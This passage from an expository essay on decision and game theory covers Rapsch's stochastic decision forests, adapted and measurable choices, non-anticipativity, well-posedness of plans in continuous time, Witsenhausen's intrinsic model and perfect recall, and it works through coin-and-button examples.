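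The four versions of the example from the first section correspond to only two of these rows. If the agent has full memory or forgets only the button, it knows how the coin landed at all three random moves. If it forgets the coin, the last row applies, whether or not it also forgets the button. Forgetting the button doesn't change the sigma-algebras because they contain only exogenous information. The agent's knowledge of its own actions has to come from the available choices, as in the outcome-set account.

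In two of the five structures, the agent learns how the coin landed only if it presses a particular button. Suppose this is button a. If the agent presses a and then guesses what it has seen, it gets 1. If it presses b, it has to guess blindly, for an expected payoff of 1/2. It should be willing to give up as much as 1/2 to press a rather than b, even though the button itself has no effect on the payoff. Rapsch relates this to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, in which an agent can give up some immediate gain to learn something useful.

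It also matters when different people take the two steps. In his thesis, Rapsch analyses a game that can be retold with the coin. The first player presses a or b, and the second player sees which button was pressed and picks one of two options. The button, the option and the coin determine which player wins 1 from the other. If the first player presses a, the second player sees the coin before choosing and can always win. If the first player presses b, the second player has to choose without seeing the coin. The first player therefore presses b. This reduces the second player's expected winnings from 1 to 0 if the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, they fall to 0.4, because the second player can bet on the more likely side.

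An agent can also learn something from still having a decision to make. In Rapsch's variant of the two-step example, the problem ends early for one combination of scenario and first action, say heads and b. Then *guess after b* exists only in the tails scenario, so an agent that reaches it knows that the coin landed tails. Only the information at *press* and at *guess after a* is left to specify. This gives four structures, and three of them never lose information.

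### When the added machinery pays off

A chance player could model every version of the coin example. The version in which only button a reveals the coin corresponds to an ordinary tree with the information sets {H, T}, {Ha}, {Ta} and {Hb, Tb}. The forest has one node fewer, but the modeller has to add three random moves and three sigma-algebras. For finite problems, and for most problems in discrete time, the chance-player model is simpler and loses nothing. Rapsch agrees that a chance player can represent many stochastic decision forests, and he argues for the new model mainly because a chance player cannot represent noise such as Brownian motion.

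Another advantage, whether or not time is continuous, is that the scenario space has no probabilities built in, so each agent can have its own. The two firms with inconsistent beliefs can therefore share a set of scenarios even though they share no *R*\*. The modeller still has to decide which sets of scenarios count as events. If there are uncountably many scenarios, this choice is a compromise, because a larger collection of events lets agents distinguish more but leaves fewer probability distributions that they could believe in.

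The single draw solves the problem only for chance. An agent in a forest can watch a Brownian price, but its own actions must still lead to exactly one outcome, so in continuous time they face the same restrictions as a chance player's actions. For agents who adjust their actions continuously, Rapsch develops a separate model based on the limits of ever finer sequences of decisions.

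## What makes a choice adapted to the agent's information

A rule that assigns an action to every scenario may require knowledge that the agent doesn't have. For example, an agent that hasn't seen the coin can't follow the rule "press a after heads and b after tails". If there are finitely many scenarios, a rule is *adapted* when it assigns the same action to any two scenarios that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts.

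There are four rules for the button: always press a, always press b, press a after heads and b after tails, and the reverse. All four are adapted if the agent has seen the coin, but only the two constant rules are adapted if it hasn't. In general, if the agent has *m* actions and its information divides the scenarios into *k* cells, there are *m*ᵏ adapted rules, because an adapted rule assigns one action to each cell. Suppose someone rolls a die and tells the agent only whether the number is odd or even. With three actions, 3² = 9 rules are adapted, out of 3⁶ = 729.

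An adapted rule need not be sensible. For example, an agent that sees how a coin landed and always guesses the opposite follows an adapted rule. A constant rule is adapted to any information, even none, and an adapted rule stays adapted if the agent learns more.

### Measurable rules

Comparing scenarios two at a time is not enough when no partition describes the agent's information. The general condition uses events instead. Let *g* be a rule from scenarios to actions, and let 𝓕 be the sigma-algebra of events that the agent can settle. Then *g* is adapted if

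{ ω : *g*(ω) ∈ *B* } ∈ 𝓕 for every measurable set *B* of actions.

For every measurable set of actions, the agent can tell whether the rule picks an action from it. Probability theorists call such a rule 𝓕-*measurable*. If there are finitely many actions, every set of actions normally counts as measurable. If the actions are numbers, the measurable sets are usually those in the smallest sigma-algebra that contains all intervals.

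As Rapsch notes, the two conditions agree if the agent's information comes from a finite or countable partition. If *g* is constant on each cell, the event that *g* takes a value in *B* is a union of cells, so the agent can tell whether it occurs. If *g* instead equals *a* in one scenario and *b* in another scenario of the same cell, the event that *g* equals *a* contains only part of that cell, so the agent cannot tell whether it occurs.

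The conditions differ for the agent from the previous section that can settle an event only if the event or its complement is countable. It can distinguish any two numbers ω between 0 and 1, so every rule passes the finite test, including "guess heads if ω ≤ 1/2". But it cannot settle whether ω ≤ 1/2, so this rule is not measurable.

The same agent shows why the condition covers sets of actions, not just single actions. Let the agent bet an amount between 0 and 1, and take the rule "bet ω". For any single amount, the agent can tell whether the rule picks it, but not whether the rule picks an amount of at most 1/2.

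### Adapted processes and non-anticipativity

In stochastic control, an agent acts repeatedly, and a filtration 𝓕(*t*) describes what it has learned about chance by time *t*. Its plan consists of a rule *g*ₜ for each time *t*. The plan is an *adapted process* if each *g*ₜ is measurable with respect to 𝓕(*t*). In continuous time, control theorists usually add conditions on how the rules fit together over time, such as predictability.

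Stochastic programming is a branch of optimisation that deals with planning under uncertainty, such as deciding how much a factory should produce before the demand is known. In this field, the same requirement is called *non-anticipativity*. *Multi-timescale Stochastic Programming with Applications in Power Systems* (2025) defines it as the requirement that decisions at stage *t* be measurable with respect to the noise from before stage *t*.

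To solve such a problem on a computer, one usually works with finitely many scenarios and gives each scenario its own copy of every decision. Let ξ(τ, ω) be the value of the noise at time τ in scenario ω, and let *x*(*t*, ω) be the decision at time *t* in that scenario. *Multi-stage Stochastic Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow with Storage* (2021), which deals with running a power grid that can store energy, states non-anticipativity as

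*x*(*t*, ω) = *x*(*t*, ω′) whenever ξ(τ, ω) = ξ(τ, ω′) for all τ ≤ *t*.

This is the finite condition from the start of the section, written as a list of equations. Here the decision at time *t* may depend on the noise at time *t*, whereas in the power-systems paper from 2025 it may depend only on earlier noise. One problem can use both conventions. In *Progressive hedging for multi-stage stochastic lot sizing problems with setup carry-over* (2025), a factory sets its production quantities using demand up to the previous period, but decides on inventory and backlogs once the current period's demand is known.

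Suppose a factory faces high or low demand in each of two periods, which gives four scenarios, and each scenario has its own copy of the factory's two output decisions. The factory chooses its first output before it observes any demand, so all four copies of that decision must be equal, which takes three equations. It chooses its second output after seeing the first period's demand. The two scenarios with high demand in the first period must therefore have the same second output, and so must the two with low demand, which takes two more equations. Eight copies and five equations leave three free decisions: one for the first period and one for the second period after each level of first-period demand.

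Without these equations, the computer would optimise each scenario separately, as if the agent knew the future. An agent that never sees the coin would appear to have an expected payoff of 1, because the computer would choose "heads" in the heads scenario and "tails" in the tails scenario. The equation that makes the two guesses equal lowers the payoff to the correct value of 1/2.

The equations are also useful for computation. *A Distributed Algorithm for Multi-scale Multi-stage Stochastic Programs* (2021) groups the scenarios at each stage into bundles that the agent cannot tell apart, and rewrites the program so that only the non-anticipativity equations connect different scenarios. Progressive hedging, the method in the lot-sizing paper, uses this structure to solve each scenario separately. It penalises differences between copies that should be equal, and repeats the process until they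 agree. Solving scenarios separately matters because their number grows quickly. Three possible noise values at each of ten stages give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 scenarios.

A fixed list of equations works only if what the agent learns about chance doesn't depend on what it does. Suppose that only button a reveals the coin. Then the agent's guesses in the two scenarios can differ if it pressed a, but must be equal if it pressed another button. A decision forest can express this easily because it attaches the agent's information to a random move, such as *guess after a*, rather than to a time.

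### Adapted choices in a decision forest

A choice in a forest is a set of outcomes, not a function from scenarios to actions, so the definition of a measurable rule doesn't apply to it directly. Rapsch instead defines an adapted choice by two conditions on where the choice is available and one on how it depends on the scenario.

A choice is *complete* if, at every random move, it is available either in all scenarios where that move exists or in none of them. This applies the same-menu rule across scenarios. For example, {HaH, HaT} is not complete, because at *press* it is available in the heads scenario but not the tails one.

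An agent that has seen the coin thus has two choices at H and two at T in the tree with a chance player, but four choices at *press* in the forest. Each of these four contains outcomes from both scenarios. For example, "press a after heads and b after tails" is the set {HaH, HaT, TbH, TbT}.

A choice is *non-redundant* if it contains outcomes only from scenarios in which it is available somewhere. In the variant where the problem ends early if the coin lands heads and the agent presses b, the choice "guess heads after pressing b" is available only in the tails scenario, so {TbH} is enough to describe it. Adding every outcome of the heads scenario would not change where the choice is available, but the larger set would be redundant.

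Neither condition prevents an agent that hasn't seen the coin from selecting {HaH, HaT, TbH, TbT}, which is available at both H and T. Excluding this choice requires knowing that HaH and TaH involve the same button, while HaH and TbH involve different ones. *Reference choices* supply this information. They are complete, non-redundant choices that the modeller attaches to a random move as a standard of comparison. At *press*, they are "press a", which is {HaH, HaT, TaH, TaT}, and "press b", which is {HbH, HbT, TbH, TbT}.

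A complete and non-redundant choice *c* is *adapted* if, for every random move *x* at which it is available and every reference choice *c*′ at *x*,

{ ω ∈ *D*(*x*) : *x*(ω) ∈ *P*(*c* ∩ *c*′) } ∈ 𝓕(*x*).

Here *D*(*x*) is the set of scenarios in which *x* exists, 𝓕(*x*) contains the events the agent can settle at *x*, and *P* gives the moves at which a choice is available. The set on the left contains the scenarios in which the agent can select *c* and *c*′ together. The agent must be able to tell whether the actual scenario is one of them.

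For *c* = {HaH, HaT, TbH, TbT} and *c*′ = "press a", the intersection is {HaH, HaT}. This set is available only at H, so the event is {heads}. Only an agent that has seen the coin can tell whether this event occurred. The table gives the events for all four choices at *press*.

| Choice at *press* | Event for "press a" | Event for "press b" | Adapted if the coin is unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | {heads, tails} | ∅ | yes |
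| Always b | ∅ | {heads, tails} | yes |
| a after heads, b after tails | {heads} | {tails} | no |
| b after heads, a after tails | {tails} | {heads} | no |

Like action labels in Kuhn's model, reference choices specify which outcomes in different scenarios belong to the same action. Changing the reference choices can therefore change which choices are adapted. Suppose the agent doesn't know how the coin landed when it guesses, and the reference choices are "right" and "wrong" instead of "guess heads" and "guess tails". Then "right" is adapted, because it matches the reference choice "right" however the coin landed and never matches "wrong". "Guess heads" is not adapted, because it matches "right" only if the coin landed heads, which the agent doesn't know. These reference choices describe an agent with a machine that reads the coin and fills in the guess.

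### When adapted choices are the same as measurable rules

Most models in control theory describe an outcome as a scenario and a path of actions over time. Rapsch considers choices of the form "if the actions before time *t* belong to a set *A* of possible histories, take the action *g*(ω) at time *t*". He proves that such a choice is adapted if *g* is measurable with respect to 𝓕(*x*) at every random move *x* where the choice is available. If *x* exists only in some scenarios, the condition applies only to the values of *g* in those scenarios.

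The converse holds only if there are enough reference choices. Suppose there are three buttons, a, b and d, and the only reference choice is "press a". An agent that hasn't seen the coin considers pressing b after heads and d after tails. This choice never agrees with "press a", so the only event to check is ∅, which every agent can settle. The choice therefore counts as adapted even though its rule is not measurable. If "press b" is also a reference choice, the agent must also settle {heads}, which it cannot do without seeing the coin, so the choice is no longer adapted.

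Rapsch's extra assumption rules out such gaps. It requires, at each random move where the choice is available, a family of action sets that generates all measurable sets of actions, meaning that the smallest sigma-algebra containing the family contains all of them. If two sets in the family overlap, their intersection must also be in the family. For each set *G* in the family, "take an action from *G*", given the same set of histories *A*, must be a reference choice. For three buttons, the sets {a} and {b} are enough. For a bet between 0 and 1, the reference choices "bet at most *r*" for all 0 ≤ *r* < 1 are enough.

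Under this assumption, every adapted choice comes from a measurable rule. For the reference choice "take an action from *G*", the agent must be able to determine whether *g*(ω) lies in *G*. The action sets for which it can determine this form a sigma-algebra that contains the generating family, and therefore all measurable sets of actions.

The theorem justifies the usual practice in control theory of specifying a choice as a measurable function of the scenario. One can read such a function as a choice in a decision forest, and so interpret it in terms of the options available at each move.

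### Why past actions need no separate condition

In a forest, as in the outcome-set account, an agent's knowledge of past actions depends on where its choices are available. An agent that remembers the button has separate choices at the random moves *guess after a* and *guess after b*. If it has forgotten the button, each of its choices is available at both moves, so they form one information set. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (Rapsch, 2024) therefore describes choices as adapted to endogenous information "by construction".

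The rules for menus prevent an agent from using an unusual choice to make its guess depend on the button. An example of such a choice is "guess heads after pressing a and tails after pressing b", which is the set {HaH, TaH, HbT, TbT}. This set is available at both guesses and satisfies the definition of an adapted choice, since it doesn't depend on the coin. But in a forest, two choices on the same menu must either coincide or be disjoint within each scenario. In the heads scenario, this set contains HaH and HbT, while "guess heads" contains HaH and HbH. They share HaH but are not the same, so they cannot both be on the menu.

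The rule applies to each scenario separately because an agent that has seen the coin needs overlapping choices. For example, "always press a" and "press a after heads and b after tails" coincide if the coin lands heads and are disjoint if it lands tails, so the rule allows both.

Heymann and colleagues instead use a single measurability condition for chance and actions, building on a model that the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen introduced in 1971. A *configuration* lists the scenario and every action, so the coin example has eight configurations. Each decision has its own sigma-algebra of sets of configurations, and a strategy for that decision must be measurable with respect to it. The sigma-algebra for the guess has two cells, one for each button if the agent remembers only the button, or one for each side of the coin if it remembers only the coin. Either way, there are 2² = 4 measurable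 rules for the guess.

This model needs a separate condition to rule out knowledge of future actions, because the measurability condition allows the sigma-algebra for the button to contain information about the guess. Heymann and colleagues mention the paradox of a person who plays first and already knows what the second player will do. This problem does not arise in a forest, because the trees determine the order of the moves.

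Requiring measurability for actions helps when there is a continuum of them. In one of Heymann and colleagues' examples, one person offers a share between 0 and 1, and another sees the offer and accepts or rejects it. The measurability condition excludes the plan of accepting exactly the offers in some non-measurable set. In a forest where the second person sees every offer exactly, each offer leads to a separate information set. Rapsch's definition of a strategy allows any combination of answers across these sets, so if the first person picks the offer at random, the probability of acceptance may be undefined.

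### Why knowledge of chance must match across an information set

Suppose that only button a reveals how the coin landed, and that the agent is meant to forget which button it pressed. When it guesses, it can infer that it pressed a if it knows how the coin landed and b if it doesn't, so it hasn't really forgotten which button it pressed.

Rapsch rules out this inconsistency with an axiom requiring an agent to have the same sigma-algebra and the same reference choices at any two of its random moves where the same choice is available. The definition of an adapted choice doesn't rule it out by itself. Suppose that only button a reveals the coin, and that "guess heads" and "guess tails" are each available after either button. Both choices are adapted, since constant rules require no knowledge. The axiom excludes them, so the modeller must define separate choices for the guesses made after each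 button.

The axiom also implies that all random moves in an information set exist in the same scenarios. In the variant that ends early after heads and b, *guess after a* exists in both scenarios but *guess after b* exists only in the tails scenario, so the two cannot share an information set, whatever the agent has seen of the coin.

A tree with a chance player needs no such axiom, because its information sets represent what the agent knows about both chance and past actions. If the agent can tell Ha from Ta but not Hb from Tb, its information sets at the guess are {Ha}, {Ta} and {Hb, Tb}, which separate the two buttons. In a forest, the modeller specifies the two kinds of information separately and must make sure they are compatible. As Rapsch observes, an agent that knows little about past actions can have only limited information about chance, because more detailed information could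 reveal those actions.

### Counting strategies in the coin example

The number of strategies is the product of the numbers of adapted choices at the agent's information sets, as in a tree. In all four versions of the example, the agent has seen the coin when it presses a button, so it has four adapted choices at that point. At the guess, an information set has four adapted choices if the agent still knows how the coin landed and two if it doesn't.

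| Version | Choices at *press* | Choices at the guess | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 4 | 4 after a, 4 after b | 4 · 4 · 4 = 64 |
| Coin forgotten | 4 | 2 after a, 2 after b | 4 · 2 · 2 = 16 |
| Button forgotten | 4 | 4, the same after a and b | 4 · 4 = 16 |
| Both forgotten | 4 | 2, the same after a and b | 4 · 2 = 8 |

These are the numbers from the tree, with the factors grouped differently. With full memory, the tree has six information sets with two choices each, and the forest has three with four choices each. The definition of an adapted choice applies to forgetful agents too, because it concerns only what the agent knows at the random moves where the choice is available.

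If the agent hasn't seen the coin when it presses a button, it has only two adapted choices at that step. Suppose it remembers which button it pressed. Then it has 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 strategies if it never sees the coin, 2 · 4 · 4 = 32 if it sees the coin after pressing either button, and 2 · 4 · 2 = 16 if only button a reveals the coin.

The counts depend on the agent having every adapted choice it could have, which another of Rapsch's axioms guarantees. If an adapted choice is available at the same moves as one of the agent's choices, and in each scenario coincides with one of the agent's choices, then it must also be one of the agent's choices. An agent that has seen the coin and can always press a or always press b must therefore also be able to press a after heads and b after tails. For an agent that hasn't seen the coin, this combination isn't adapted, so the axiom doesn't add it.

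### An option that expires

An agent may be unable to follow a rule because it lacks information or because it has no decision left to make. Rapsch's option, which expires when the price of a security first reaches 2, shows the difference.

In a simplified version, the price starts at 1 and rises by 0.50 or falls by 0.25 on each of two days, and the holder can exercise the option after each change. The four scenarios are UU, UD, DU and DD, where U is a rise and D is a fall.

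| Scenario | Price on day 1 | Price on day 2 | Can the holder still exercise on day 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UU | 1.50 | 2.00 | no, the option has expired |
| UD | 1.50 | 1.25 | yes, unless already exercised |
| DU | 0.75 | 1.25 | yes, unless already exercised |
| DD | 0.75 | 0.50 | yes, unless already exercised |

Exercising on day 2 in scenario UU is *not available*, even to a holder who knows the scenario, because the forest contains no move at which the holder could do this.

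Exercising on day 1 in scenario UU but not in UD is *available but not adapted*. The holder can exercise on day 1 in either scenario, so the forest contains all the necessary moves. But the day 1 price is 1.50 in both, so the holder cannot yet tell them apart. Of the 2⁴ = 16 rules for day 1, only 2² = 4 are adapted for a holder who has seen the first price change.

On day 2, a rule has to cover only the three remaining scenarios, so there are 2³ = 8 rules. All of them are adapted if the holder has seen both price changes. If the holder looks at the price for the first time on day 2, UD and DU look the same, so only four rules are adapted. A holder who never looks at the price has just two adapted rules, to exercise or not to exercise. Even this holder can rule out UU, because under UU there would be no decision to make.

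In Rapsch's original example, the price moves continuously. Any rule that specifies whether to exercise at time *t* in each scenario where the price has stayed below 2 gives a complete and non-redundant choice. With enough reference choices, the choice is adapted exactly when the rule is measurable. A holder who watches the price can exercise if it is now above 1.8. The rule "exercise now if the price will reach 2 within a week" also gives a complete and non-redundant choice, but in a typical model of share prices the holder cannot know in advance whether the price will reach 2.

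### Strategies

A strategy assigns to each of the agent's information sets an adapted choice that is available there. In symbols, if 𝔓 is the collection of the agent's information sets and *A*(𝔭) is the menu at the information set 𝔭, a strategy is a function *s* on 𝔓 with

*s*(𝔭) ∈ *A*(𝔭) for every 𝔭 in 𝔓.

The information sets here consist of random moves, so they describe only what the agent knows about past actions. The agent's knowledge of the scenario determines which choices are available. Every available choice is adapted, so every strategy is too, and the definition of a strategy needs no separate measurability condition. Rapsch shows that one can equivalently define a strategy as a function on random moves or on individual moves, provided it is constant on each information set. The version with individual moves corresponds to Kuhn's definition.

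If the agent remembers everything, its strategy in the coin example has three entries. One of the 64 possible strategies is "press a after heads and b after tails" at *press*, "guess what the coin showed" at *guess after a*, and "always guess heads" at *guess after b*. An agent that has forgotten which button it pressed cannot use this strategy, because its two guesses belong to one information set and it must select the same choice for both.

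Control theorists call a plan *open loop* if it doesn't respond to past actions and *closed loop* if it can respond to the whole history of actions. In the coin example, the 16 strategies of the agent that has forgotten the button are open loop, while an agent with full memory can use all 64 closed-loop strategies. Rapsch warns against confusing a closed loop with detailed information about chance. An agent may learn a lot about the scenario without being able to respond to what others have done, or see every past action and learn nothing about chance. The difference matters most when several agents interact, because what one agent does can depend on how another would respond to an action that nobody ends up taking.

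## When a plan leads to exactly one outcome

In the coin example, we can find where a plan leads by picking a scenario, looking up what the plan selects at *press*, going to the next node, and looking up the guess there. Each plan therefore leads to exactly one outcome in each scenario. This procedure requires a next node. In continuous time there is none, and a plan can select an available, adapted choice at every node and still lead to no outcome, or to many.

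### Two rules in continuous time

Suppose an agent plays 0 or 1 at every time *t* ≥ 0 and remembers everything it has played. There is only one scenario, so every choice is adapted. Two plans both play 0 at time 0 and follow a rule at all later times.

- The *once* rule: play 1 at *t* if you have not played 1 at any time in (0, *t*), and otherwise play 0.
- The *streak* rule: play 1 at *t* if you have played 1 at every time in (0, *t*), and otherwise play 0.

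No path follows the once rule. Suppose the agent plays 1 at some time *t* > 0. Then it played 0 at all times in (0, *t*), including *t*/2. But the rule allows 0 at *t*/2 only if the agent played 1 earlier, which it didn't. So the agent never plays 1 after time 0. But then the rule requires it to play 1 at every *t* > 0, a contradiction.

Infinitely many paths follow the streak rule. For any *s* ≥ 0, the agent can play 1 up to and including time *s*, then 0 at all later times. Up to time *s* its streak is unbroken, so the rule requires 1. At any time *t* > *s*, it has already played 0 at some time between *s* and *t*, so the rule requires 0. Playing 1 forever also follows the rule.

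Both problems arise because there is no first time after 0. If the once rule also covered time 0, the agent would play 1 at time 0 and 0 at every later time, so the rule would produce a single path.

Rapsch gives a two-player example that amounts to the streak rule with 0 and 1 swapped. Suppose two firms each stay out of a market as long as neither has entered. They may stay out forever or both be in the market at all times after *u*, for any *u* ≥ 0. In the second case, both are still out at time *u*, and at any later time both have already been in for a while, so there is no first time at which either firm is in the market.

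The same thing can happen in discrete time. *Games with infinite past* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan, 2025) studies games with the stages …, −2, −1, 0, which have a last stage but no first. One of its examples is the once rule with the two actions swapped, and again no path follows it. Exactly two paths follow the plan "repeat your previous action", one with only 0s and one with only 1s. If we know everything that happened before some stage, the plan determines the rest, because only finitely many stages remain. But the plan doesn't determine what happened before that stage.

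Letting the agent act only at times 0, *h*, 2*h* and so on, and then making *h* smaller, does not fix this. With the once rule, the agent plays 1 at time *h* and 0 afterwards. As *h* shrinks, the 1 moves towards time 0 and disappears in the limit, leaving a path of 0s that breaks the rule. With the streak rule, the agent has made no decisions between 0 and *h*, so its streak is trivially unbroken and it plays 1 forever. But if we count the 0 from time 0 as still in force until *h*, it plays 0 forever, so the limit depends on how we set up the grid.

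### The order condition

An outcome *w* is *compatible* with a plan *s* if no choice along its path rules it out. In symbols,

*w* ∈ *s*(*x*) for every move *x* with *w* ∈ *x*.

If there are several agents, this must hold for each of them. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger express the same idea as a fixed point. They take the intersection of all the choices that the plan makes along the path of *w*,

*R*ₛ(*w*) = ⋂ { *s*(*x*) : *w* ∈ *x* },

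and define the plan's outcome as the only *w* with *R*ₛ(*w*) = {*w*}.

Suppose the coin landed heads, and an agent with full memory plans to press a and guess heads. The path of HaH goes through H and Ha. Within the heads tree, the plan's choices at those two moves are {HaH, HaT} and {HaH}. Their intersection is {HaH}, so HaH is the outcome. The path of HaT goes through the same two moves, but HaT isn't in the intersection, so it is not compatible with the plan.

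Rapsch calls a decision problem *well-posed* if three conditions hold from every point in it, including points that a plan would avoid. Every outcome that is still possible is compatible with some plan, every plan has a compatible outcome (existence), and no plan has more than one (uniqueness). Rapsch proves that the first condition always holds, so only existence and uniqueness can fail.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger found that both depend on the order of the nodes. A *chain* is a set of nodes in which any two are nested, so they all lie on one path. A tree is *up-discrete* if every non-empty chain has a largest node, which is also the earliest because nodes shrink along a path. Continuous time violates this condition, because the nodes at times *t* > 0 on a path have no earliest one.

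Up-discreteness is necessary for every plan to lead to exactly one outcome, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose an agent acts at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and at time 1 the tree splits in two without anyone making a decision. The agent's plan cannot determine which branch comes next. A second condition, *regularity*, excludes such splits by requiring that, for every node other than the root, the nodes before it have a greatest lower bound. Together the two conditions are equivalent to well-posedness.

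Up-discreteness and regularity guarantee uniqueness. Suppose that two different paths follow the same plan. Up-discreteness implies that one path has a first node that is not on the other. Regularity implies that the paths separated at a move just before this node. But the plan makes the same choice at that move on both paths, so both continue to the same node, which is a contradiction.

Under this condition, a path may go on forever, as when an agent can stop or continue at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it must have a beginning. For problems whose outcomes are paths of actions over time, Rapsch shows that well-posedness holds exactly when the decision times are *well-ordered*, meaning that every non-empty set of them has an earliest element. The times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … followed by 1 are well-ordered, but the times 1, 1/2, 1/4, … are not, because they have no earliest element. The once rule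 fails there for the same reason as before.

### Checking one scenario at a time

Rapsch proves that a problem with chance is well-posed if and only if, for every scenario, the ordinary decision problem in that scenario's tree is well-posed. This ordinary problem includes only the part of each choice that lies in the tree. The result holds even though a plan in a decision forest can respond to what the agent has learned about the scenario.

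This test doesn't depend on the agent's information or on any probabilities, because once we fix a scenario, an adapted choice is a set of outcomes like any other. Brownian noise is therefore not a problem if the agents themselves act in discrete time.

The test also rules out plans that have an outcome after only some chance events. Suppose an agent in continuous time sees a fair coin at time 0, then follows the once rule after heads and always plays 0 after tails. This plan is adapted, but it has an outcome only if the coin lands tails. Its expected payoff is undefined because, with probability 1/2, there is no outcome to evaluate.

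### Why not simply exclude the bad plans?

Many models of continuous-time games keep the tree and restrict the plans. *Strategies in deterministic totally-ordered-time games* (2022) describes two such restrictions by Kamada and Rao. A plan is *traceable* if some path follows it whatever the other players do, and *frictional* if its player moves only finitely often in any finite stretch of time. If playing 1 counts as a move and playing 0 as doing nothing, the once rule is not traceable, and the streak rule is not frictional because an agent can follow it by playing 1 at every moment up to *s*.

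Rapsch objects that such restrictions in control theory make the choices available now depend on later decisions, and the same objection applies here. Suppose we allow only plans that lead to exactly one path from time 0. Consider an agent that intends to play 0 from then on if it plays 1 at time 0, and to follow the once rule if it plays 0. This agent may play 1 at time 0, because that leads to a single path, but it may not play 0, because that leads to none. If it instead intended to play 0 at all later times whatever happened, it could start with either action. So whether the agent may play 0 at time 0 depends on what it would do afterwards, even though the node is the same in both cases.

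In a decision tree, by contrast, the menu depends only on where the agent is, and any combination of available choices is a plan. I think the objection is strongest when several agents interact. Equilibrium concepts for dynamic games depend on whether an agent could do better by changing its decision at a particular point, so we need to know which changes are possible there.

Restricting outcomes instead of plans can still leave a plan with no outcome. For example, if only right-continuous paths are allowed, so that the action at any time continues for at least a moment, then no path follows the simple plan "play 1 at time 0 and 0 at all later times".

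Rapsch also discusses a model by Alós-Ferrer and Johannes Kern in which players choose how long to wait after each action. An agent that plays 0 at time 0 must then pick a positive waiting time, so there is a first moment at which it can play 1. This makes the problem well-posed, but Rapsch doubts that the model really describes interaction in continuous time, since nobody can act while the players are waiting.

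Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues keep all the plans and change the solution concept. Their equilibrium consists of a plan for each player and a path that follows those plans. This avoids having to pick one of several paths, but a combination of plans that no path follows cannot be part of an equilibrium. The usual method for solving finite games, working backwards from the last stage, may fail because it can produce such a combination.

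### Witsenhausen's model without a tree

In the models so far, the tree determines who acts before whom. Witsenhausen's *intrinsic model* has no tree and starts from what each agent knows. An "agent" here makes only one decision, so a person who decides twice counts as two agents. Each agent *a* has a set of actions and an *information field*, the sigma-algebra of sets of configurations with respect to which its strategy λₐ must be measurable. To find out what happens in scenario ω, one solves the equations

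*u*ₐ = λₐ(ω, *u*) for every agent *a*,

where *u* lists everyone's actions. As Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, point out, these equations can have no solution, one solution or many. The model is *solvable* if they have exactly one for every combination of strategies and every scenario.

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose 0 or 1, and neither sees the other's choice. Each has only two strategies, "always 0" and "always 1", and every pair of strategies gives exactly one solution. Unlike in Kuhn's trees, we don't need to decide which of them goes first.

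Now suppose that each sees the other's action before choosing. Each then has four strategies, and the table gives the number of solutions for each combination.

| Alice's strategy | Bob: always 0 | Bob: always 1 | Bob: copy Alice | Bob: do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy Bob | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

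If Alice and Bob copy each other, there are two solutions, since they can both play 0 or both play 1. If Alice copies Bob and Bob does the opposite of Alice, there is no solution, because their actions would have to be both equal and different. Twelve of the sixteen combinations lead to exactly one outcome, but solvability requires all sixteen to do so.

A single agent can cause the same problem if its information depends on its own action. The strategy "do what I am doing" then has several solutions, and "do something else" has none if there are only two actions. Heymann and colleagues prove that in a solvable model no agent's information can depend on its own action.

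### Causality

Witsenhausen solves this by requiring an order of play. A model is *causal* if one can order the agents so that each agent's information depends only on the scenario and the actions of agents before it. If Alice sees Bob's action but Bob doesn't see hers, the model is causal, with Bob first. If each sees the other's action, neither can go first, so the model isn't causal.

The order may differ between configurations. For a list of agents *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ, let *H*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) be the set of configurations in which these agents act first, in this order. Causality requires that for every such list and every event *G* that *a*ₖ can settle,

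*H*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) ∩ *G* depends only on ω and the actions of *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ₋₁.

If we take *G* to be the set of all configurations, the condition implies that chance and earlier actions determine who acts next.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob both see the result of a coin toss. After heads, Alice acts first and Bob sees her action. After tails, Bob acts first and Alice sees his. No fixed order of play works for both results, because each player sometimes sees the other's action, but the model is still causal. Alice's strategy chooses 0 or 1 in each of three situations: heads, tails when Bob plays 0, and tails when Bob plays 1. She therefore has 2³ = 8 strategies, and so does Bob. Each of the 64 pairs of strategies gives exactly one solution for each side of the coin.

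Witsenhausen proved that every causal model is solvable. The first agent's information depends only on the scenario, so its strategy determines its action. Its action and the scenario then determine the second agent's action under that agent's strategy, and so on. The argument needs a first agent, which Witsenhausen's model always has because it has finitely many agents. If we instead describe the once rule with a separate agent for every time *t* > 0, each of whom sees all earlier actions, the agents are ordered by time but none is first, and the equations have no solution.

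A solvable model need not be causal. Heymann and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, Bob and Carol, who sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each reaches out a hand to the left or right. If two people's hands meet, the third person hears a clap, and each person's decision can depend on whether they hear one. Every combination of strategies has exactly one solution, so the game is solvable. But it isn't causal, because nobody can go first when each person has to wait for the other two before deciding.

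## Perfect recall: its definitions, its parts and its interpretation

Every plan in the coin example leads to exactly one outcome for each side of the coin, even if the agent forgets the coin, the button or both. So a problem can be well-posed even if the agent lacks perfect recall. Kuhn introduced perfect recall as a separate condition, which he needed for a theorem about randomised plans. Later authors have defined it in other ways.

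### Four definitions

Kuhn's definition from 1953 compares information sets with plans. A move is *possible* under a plan if chance and the other agents can act so that the agent reaches the move while following the plan. Let Poss(*s*) be the set of the agent's moves that are possible under the plan *s*. The agent has perfect recall if, for every plan *s* and every information set *I* of the agent,

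if *I* ∩ Poss(*s*) ≠ ∅, then *I* ⊆ Poss(*s*).

Under perfect recall, if a plan leaves one move in an information set possible, it must leave all of them possible. Suppose an agent plans to press a after heads and b after tails, but will later forget how the coin landed. This plan leaves Ha possible but not Ta. Both belong to the information set {Ha, Ta}, so the agent doesn't have perfect recall.

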